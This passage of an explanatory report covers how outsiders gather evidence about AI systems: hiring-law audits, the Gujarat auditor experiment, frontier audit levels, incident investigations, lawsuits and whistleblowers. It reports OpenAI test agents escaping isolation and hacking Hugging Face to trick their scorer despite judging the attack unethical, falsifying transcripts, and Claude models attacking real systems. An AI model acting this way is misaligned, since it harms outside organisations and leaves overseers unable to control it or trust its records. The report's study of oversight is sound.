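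In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller (a different office from the city comptroller that examined ShotSpotter) published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

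According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law relies on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

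If the city's personnel office were in New York, it would have to make sure the résumé screener had been audited, because the law puts that duty on employers, not vendors. It could ask the vendor for the results from individual employers and for the ratio at the cut-off it plans to use.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of the New York evidence can show how much auditors' dependence on their clients changes what they report. The best causal evidence comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

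Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a treatment group. For those plants:

- the researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
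- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning (*back-checks*);
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers secretly back-checked some of these plants too, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

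Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay it, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

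The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The biggest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. A buyer of AI software could likewise ask what an audit cost and how many days it took.

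### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show which reforms produced the results. They argue that the reforms support each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still pay an assigned auditor privately for a good report. A government that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less.

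Back-checks should be easier for hiring software than for factories, because an applicant's recorded score stays the same while pollution changes from day to day. A second auditor could recalculate the ratios from the same records and check whether the employer had left any records out. Frontier models are harder to recheck. The second auditor would need the same version and settings, and two honest testers might still disagree because one was better at drawing out dangerous behaviour.

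The reforms would do less to fix problems caused by the rules themselves. A randomly chosen auditor in New York could still use pooled data and compare groups at the median, because the law permits both. More accurate reports also might not make the software fairer. The Gujarat plants had legal limits to meet and a regulator that punished them, while Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, so any pressure to reduce it would have to come from lawsuits or embarrassed customers.

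Random assignment also works better when there are many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors of hiring software, and frontier AI has only a handful of specialist evaluators. With so few, a randomly assigned auditor would soon get the same client again and could still hope to win other work from it.

Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on professional rules alone, since Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licences. Brundage and colleagues discuss other ways to pay AI auditors, such as through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend a particular one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026, before it became entrenched for clients to pay their own auditors.

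### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a frontier developer must address broader questions than whether a ratio exceeds 0.8, such as whether the company follows its own safety policy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The level describes the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are poor.

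| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
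| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
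| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they repeat a sample of its internal tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This would address several weaknesses of system cards, because an outsider could see whether the published results were typical of all results. The third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

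Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and think the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, when they wrote, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and said AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits, but they openly say what lower-level audits can't detect.

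### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
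2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has committed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each is to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum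 internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to convene the board committee by then.

The dated commitments set a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit. They also don't specify how much access the auditor will get, how its independence will be judged or whether the findings will be made public. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm to test a single model through an API for three weeks, or by opening its records to one for six months.

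The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a contract signed in December may not specify what the auditor should check the controls against. The standards are also internal, so a company can set a low one and pass. This could be a reasonable way to start quickly if later audits use common standards, which the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop. The pledge does go further than Local Law 144 in covering how a company monitors its models and responds to problems, not just a table of results.

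### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Audits could be too expensive for smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit. They propose matching the level of assurance to the risk, which seems right, since a million dollars is a small expense for a company that trains the most advanced models. They also hope that automation will bring costs down. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and nobody has yet had to price the higher levels of assurance.

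Companies also have good reasons to guard their secrets. An auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them, and one that works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Firms negotiating a merger solve a similar problem by letting a separate team see confidential files in a controlled environment. AI developers could require auditors to work on company premises or on monitored computers. Software can also let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing its internals or the company seeing the test questions. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Protecting secrets is a weaker excuse for withholding an audit's conclusions. METR, for example, has read an unredacted safety document and then told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

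The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluated frontier AI safety full-time for specialist non-profits and government institutes. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Accounting and security firms could supply staff for some of the work, such as checking whether a company follows its written procedures, while specialists test the models. But growing fast could mean hiring people who can complete a checklist but can't recognise a dangerous result.

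Having few clients also threatens an auditor's independence. In other fields, a common benchmark is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. To stay below the limit, it would need other clients or fees paid from a common fund.

The most serious objection is that audits may make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. An audit that assumes the company is honest will also not protect people from deception. Even financial auditors, who have much more experience and stronger legal powers than AI auditors, missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

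Brundage and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring every report to state its scope and level of assurance. That would help careful readers, though a company could still shorten the report to "independently audited" in a press release. The city's personnel office can get much of the same information by asking the résumé vendor for the contract section that defines the audit's scope and for a list of every audit the vendor has commissioned, including unpublished ones.

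## Investigations with access to company records

After a serious failure, a company sometimes lets outsiders read its internal records of what happened. These records can show why a system failed, which a test score or a news report seldom does. But the company usually decides which records to hand over, as it does in an audit it pays for. Regulators, courts and employees sometimes disclose other records.

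The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran tens of thousands of agents that it intended to isolate from each other and from the internet. Some of the agents discovered that they could use a shared internal system to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They found passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, and used them to help break into Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13 they took control of some of its servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible,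 and said so publicly the next day.

### Three accounts of the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. The company's staff used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then used a model they could run on their own computers.

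Hugging Face followed this with a more technical report on July 29. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But a victim's log records only what an attacker did, so Carreira had to infer intent from actions.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on August 26. It begins in May, long before Hugging Face could have noticed anything. OpenAI describes several occasions on which staff might have stopped the agents:

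- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, after an automatic alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the shared system had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on July 7.
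- On July 8, agents set up a new message board.

OpenAI discovered the attack only after a July 19 alert about agents' activity on its own systems. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff didn't notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that some staff had noticed, but that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how important it was. This account is more damaging to the company, which therefore had little reason to invent it, so it is probably true.

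OpenAI wrote much less about its own decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi (2026) complained that the company reflected too little on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the company had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

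The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote it after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

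They also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test.

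If the agents were only trying to get the answers, developers could prevent a repeat by storing answers more securely. But agents that try to deceive a scorer could cause trouble in any test that they expect someone to grade.

The agents' reasoning also makes their conduct look worse than Hugging Face's log did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

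| Account | Evidence behind it | What it added | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Logs from its own servers | The first public description of the attack | Who was responsible, and why |
| OpenAI, August 26 | The company's own records | Events since May, missed warnings, attacks on OpenAI's own systems | The agents' exact instructions; much about how managers made decisions |
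| METR and Redwood, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | The agents' motives, teamwork and attempts to falsify records | The cause in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's response |

### Six days on site

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, rather than the two originally planned. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts, including those of nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. They revised their report substantially each time, so the two-day version would have given readers a much poorer account.

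To check that the larger set of transcripts was close to complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Outside investigators can use this kind of check whenever a company supplies two sets of records that should match.

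The 1,300 transcripts were too long for a team of three to read, with many running to millions of *tokens* (words or parts of words). If they averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit of a frontier developer.

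These AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

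GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have caught any. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. They tried to fool the scorer by making transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but their search missed some they later found by other means, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the message board itself, but they couldn't rule it out because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained control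 of the system that stored it.

A developer's logs are therefore weaker evidence if the agents they describe can access them. The proposals described earlier to make developers preserve data would need to specify that agents cannot edit it.

### Was it independent?

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 onwards. That excluded the message boards in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. The investigators did not examine:

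- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked.

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private version had more than 100.

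Critics argued that a report produced on these terms was not independent. OpenAI could narrow the questions, cut the text and decline to invite the same people back, and still take credit for allowing an independent investigation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

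The investigators agreed with OpenAI before starting that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not. They took no fee. But they acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

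The critics are right about the scope, but their objection is weaker for the findings. To remove an important finding, OpenAI would have had to let the report mention the gap or rely on the investigators to mislead readers. The published findings are also unflattering, since they include hundreds of agents joining an attack and dozens falsifying records. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it provides almost none about how well OpenAI managed them. For that, the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues neither saw before publication nor checked.

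The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation needs. Outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, the investigators had most of the transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, but they had none of the other access on the list.

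### Anthropic's reports on its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins, so without this review the public might never have learned of them.

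Claude attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can, because Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and doesn't say how many actually had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be 1%.

Anthropic blamed the incidents more on faults in the test setup than on the models' aims, but its own report gives some reason to disagree. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but that didn't make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that its planned attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible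 sign of progress because that model was the newest, but cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend.

A company may prefer either diagnosis, because blaming the test setup suggests that the product is sound, while blaming the model can distract from careless engineering. In an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf accuses OpenAI of using the model as a distraction, arguing that talk of rogue models excuses the company while making its products look powerful. The published facts fit a mixture of both causes at each company, since better isolation would have prevented the break-ins and better-behaved models would have stopped when they recognised what they were doing.

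In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering outsiders' systems without permission, adding to the July count (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The British AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access by design in those tests, so a faulty connection can't explain the actions.

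Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, on wider terms than OpenAI's. Anthropic says that the investigation will last eight weeks, with an option to extend, and that METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic also talked about letting METR run the models involved. These terms would let METR examine whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which was one of the questions excluded from the OpenAI investigation.

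### Outside reviews of risk reports

Outsiders can also check a company's safety claims before anything has gone wrong. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic gave METR full and redacted drafts and answered questions with further unpublished evidence. METR (2025) found that the evidence was reasonably complete and that the redactions were justified and accurately marked. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so the review may also have improved it. But METR had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, and did not think its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

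The same month, METR published a much narrower review of OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain the model to become dangerous, and METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the testing method. As with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve the published text, which METR discloses at the top of the review.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's analysis of a training error in which OpenAI accidentally graded a model's written reasoning, similar to the error at Google described earlier. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood also used the review to invite other companies to send it similar documents, so it had some interest in appearing easy to work with.

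METR obtained better terms for a May 2026 report on the risk of agents causing harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their reasoning. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Covering four companies also makes it harder for any one of them to punish METR for criticism, since METR can continue its work with the others.

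### Demands from regulators and politicians

A company can refuse a reviewer's request, but refusing a legal demand can lead to court. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

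These demands could produce the records that were missing from the voluntary reports, such as messages between managers after the early warnings at OpenAI. So far the public has learned little from them beyond the fact that the investigation exists. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and then it publishes the evidence that supports its complaint. It also looks for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may have no reason to pursue a dangerous failure if the company misled nobody about it.

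Politicians without subpoena power can get even less information. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026), and promised hearings if Democrats won the House in the November elections.

In at least one other case, agents used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web reports that roughly half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic in public server logs came from the cloud service OpenAI uses. Neither fact proves who ran the agents, since anyone can choose such a name or rent space on that service. But the European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, which may explain why Euractiv,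 as described earlier, listed the case as unreported.

### Evidence from lawsuits

People who sue a company can demand its records if they bear on the case. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find the data its car had recorded around the time of the collision. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025, a jury found the company partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A voluntary safety report would have been very unlikely to include the crash data.

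Lawsuits against chatbot developers have made private conversations public. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and quoted many of his exchanges with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI had a record of the danger while the conversations were happening. Its average failure rates on test conversations could not have shown this.

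Each side in a lawsuit chooses the evidence that helps it. OpenAI replied that the family had quoted selectively, and that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't judge which side's selection was more misleading. Both sides' claims could be true, because a chatbot can tell someone to seek help many times and still give dangerous answers in between.

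Even a large release of records may be useful for answering only one narrow question. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve most of the conversations that users had marked for deletion. Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI, news outlets get green light to proceed with chat sampling plan*, reports that the news organisations suing OpenAI agreed to receive keyword counts not linked to particular conversations or users. This arrangement protects users' privacy, and the counts may help show how often ChatGPT draws on news articles, but they would be almost useless for finding out how often it gives dangerous advice.

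Court records are also a poor sample of harm, because they cover only people who knew they had been harmed and could find a lawyer. Many cases settle before any documents become public. Still, if documents from the case against Workday become public, they could include the screening records needed to study the outcomes of hiring software.

### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal problems that outsiders would not know to ask about. In late July 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had found other cases of agents escaping, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents*. OpenAI had not yet published its account of the events since May, and readers who had seen only its first announcement might have thought the attack on Hugging Face was an isolated accident.

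Employees can also explain why a company made a decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article republished by Khaleej Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had already admitted that, before it released the sycophantic update of April 2025, some testers felt something was wrong with it. According to the article, the update had done well in a trial partly because people who used it were more likely to return each day. This suggests a commercial motive that OpenAI had not made clear in its own explanation.

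Like companies, employees choose what to reveal. Someone who left after a dispute may remember mostly the bad decisions, and someone who still owns shares may keep quiet about them. An engineer may know about one alarming incident without knowing how the company dealt with it. Readers can't assess the motives of an unnamed source, so an account confirmed by several employees or by a document is much stronger evidence than one unnamed source's account alone.

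Some public resignations contain little evidence about a system's behaviour. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay quoted by Currier (2026), she wrote that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her statement is informed testimony about the company's priorities, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had become less safe.

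Legal protection affects which employees speak and to whom. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, but it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, so the people who spoke to Reuters could not have relied on it. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but a dangerous decision about an AI system may not break any law. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act and, in some circumstances,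 those who go public.

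## Reference checks with earlier customers

Earlier customers may also know things about a system that its vendor has not published. In a *reference check*, a buyer asks them how the system performed. Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a non-profit that advises governments on purchasing, tells public buyers of AI to "always check references with other governments". The answers are much less useful if the vendor chooses which customers give them.

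### Choosing whom to call

Suppose 10 of the résumé vendor's 40 past customers were dissatisfied. If the vendor picks three references, it can choose three satisfied customers. If the city's personnel office picks three at random from the full list, the chance that all three are satisfied is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or 41%. With ten random calls, the chance that all ten are satisfied falls to 3.5%.

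The vendor's customer list has to include customers who left. If eight of the ten dissatisfied customers have cancelled and the vendor lists only the 32 customers who remain, random calls are much less likely to reach a dissatisfied one.

| Number of calls | Chance that all are happy: vendor picks | Random, from all 40 | Random, from the 32 who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 100% | 41% | 82% |
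| 5 | up to 100% | 22% | 71% |
| 10 | up to 100% | 3.5% | 47% |

A vendor may refuse to share the list because its customers' names are confidential. It could instead number the customers, give only the size, start date and end date of each contract, and let the office pick by number which customers to call. The office can check the list for gaps against press releases, public contracts and the incident databases.

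Some customers will refuse to talk, and dissatisfied ones may have more reason to refuse, especially if they settled a dispute with the vendor. If four out of ten customers don't answer, good reviews from the other six are weaker evidence than good reviews from six customers chosen at random. The office should record each refusal rather than just replace that customer with a more willing one.

Calls to randomly chosen customers show roughly how common dissatisfaction is. The office should also call some customers who left and some who were hiring for similar jobs. A customer may have cancelled because it merged with another company or found something cheaper, so a cancelled contract doesn't prove that the product was bad.

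### What to ask for

An employer can be happy with a biased product because it saves recruiters time, so the office should ask earlier customers for records as well as opinions. It should first ask which version the customer used, because an update can make that customer's experience obsolete.

| Ask the customer for | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version, settings, type of job and number of applications | Whether the experience applies to the product on offer | The vendor may have updated the product without telling the customer |
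| The complaint log, including rejected complaints | Kinds of failure | Applicants may not have known that software scored them |
| How often staff overrode the system | Outputs that experienced people thought were wrong | Staff may rarely check the outputs |
| Selection and error rates by group, with the counts | Bias | Small numbers |
| Reasons for stopping or cutting back | Problems that the vendor didn't fix | The person who knew may have left |

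Override rates are particularly easy to misread. Recruiters who overrode 1% of the scores may have agreed with the other 99% or never looked at them. If they reviewed only 2%, they overrode half of those.

The Australian Government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) includes similar questions for vendors, on topics such as known failure points, ways for people to question and override outputs, and how quickly the vendor reports incidents. A buyer can put the same questions to the vendor and its customers and compare the answers. The comparison might show, for example, that a vendor who promises to report incidents within a day took three weeks to report one to a customer.

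### What vendors write in questionnaires

Many American public agencies begin with a written questionnaire. The best known is the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 850 public agencies as of August 2025. The FactSheet asks vendors what biases and errors the system has, how often they update the model, and whether a customer can stay on the current version. It also asks whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias and whether the agency can read the study. It doesn't ask about earlier customers or ended contracts, so buyers have to add those questions.

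In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave numbers that readers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One reported a 70–90% cut in report-writing time, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

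Vendors were vague for several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms, so some vendors treated them as advertising, and others feared that competitors would read about their methods. Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor, alongside independent audits, pilots and tests. They also suggest that the coalition help governments share their experiences as customers.

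According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the coalition began after city staff found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data, then learned from talking to other agencies that they had the same concerns. A presentation by the GovAI Coalition describes a registry in which agencies could report that they had used a vendor's AI and review it. Kuehnert and colleagues were still recommending something similar in 2026, so such reviews were probably not yet in general use.

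### Why a satisfied customer may not know about bias

Customers can only report what they have noticed, and few would notice bias without looking for it. To recruiters, a biased résumé screener looks like one that works, because they see the applicants it forwards and seldom see the others.

Hospitals are better placed to check, since they find out what happened to their patients. But *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, in which 61% evaluated accuracy locally and only 44% assessed bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often than rural ones and those serving the most deprived areas. So a hospital that calls a random peer for a reference is more likely than not to reach one that has not assessed bias.

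A "yes" can also mean very little, because a hospital that has checked one model out of 20 can truthfully say that it checks for bias. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asks what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI it has evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias and after launch, and those are good questions for a reference call too.

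Suppose the résumé screener is biased at all 40 employers, but only four have compared results by group. If the office called three employers at random, it would have a 72% chance of reaching none of those four. With ten calls, the chance would be 30%. An employer that made the comparison may also have had too few applicants to rule out chance, as in the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women. Combined results from ten such employers could settle the question even though no single employer's could. The office could ask each one for its counts, calculate the gap between groups at each employer and average the gaps. Adding all the applicants together instead could hide a problem at one employer, as it can in the pooled audits posted in New York.

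### How well references predict performance

No study appears to have tested whether reference checks predict how well an AI system will work for its next customer. The closest evidence comes from research on hiring people.

QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes references as moderately associated with job performance. It relies on a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter that put the correlation at 0.26, which would account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Reference Checking* ranks references above years of education or experience as a predictor, but below tests of cognitive ability. The Conversation calls the correlation small and notes that most job seekers can find at least one colleague willing to praise them.

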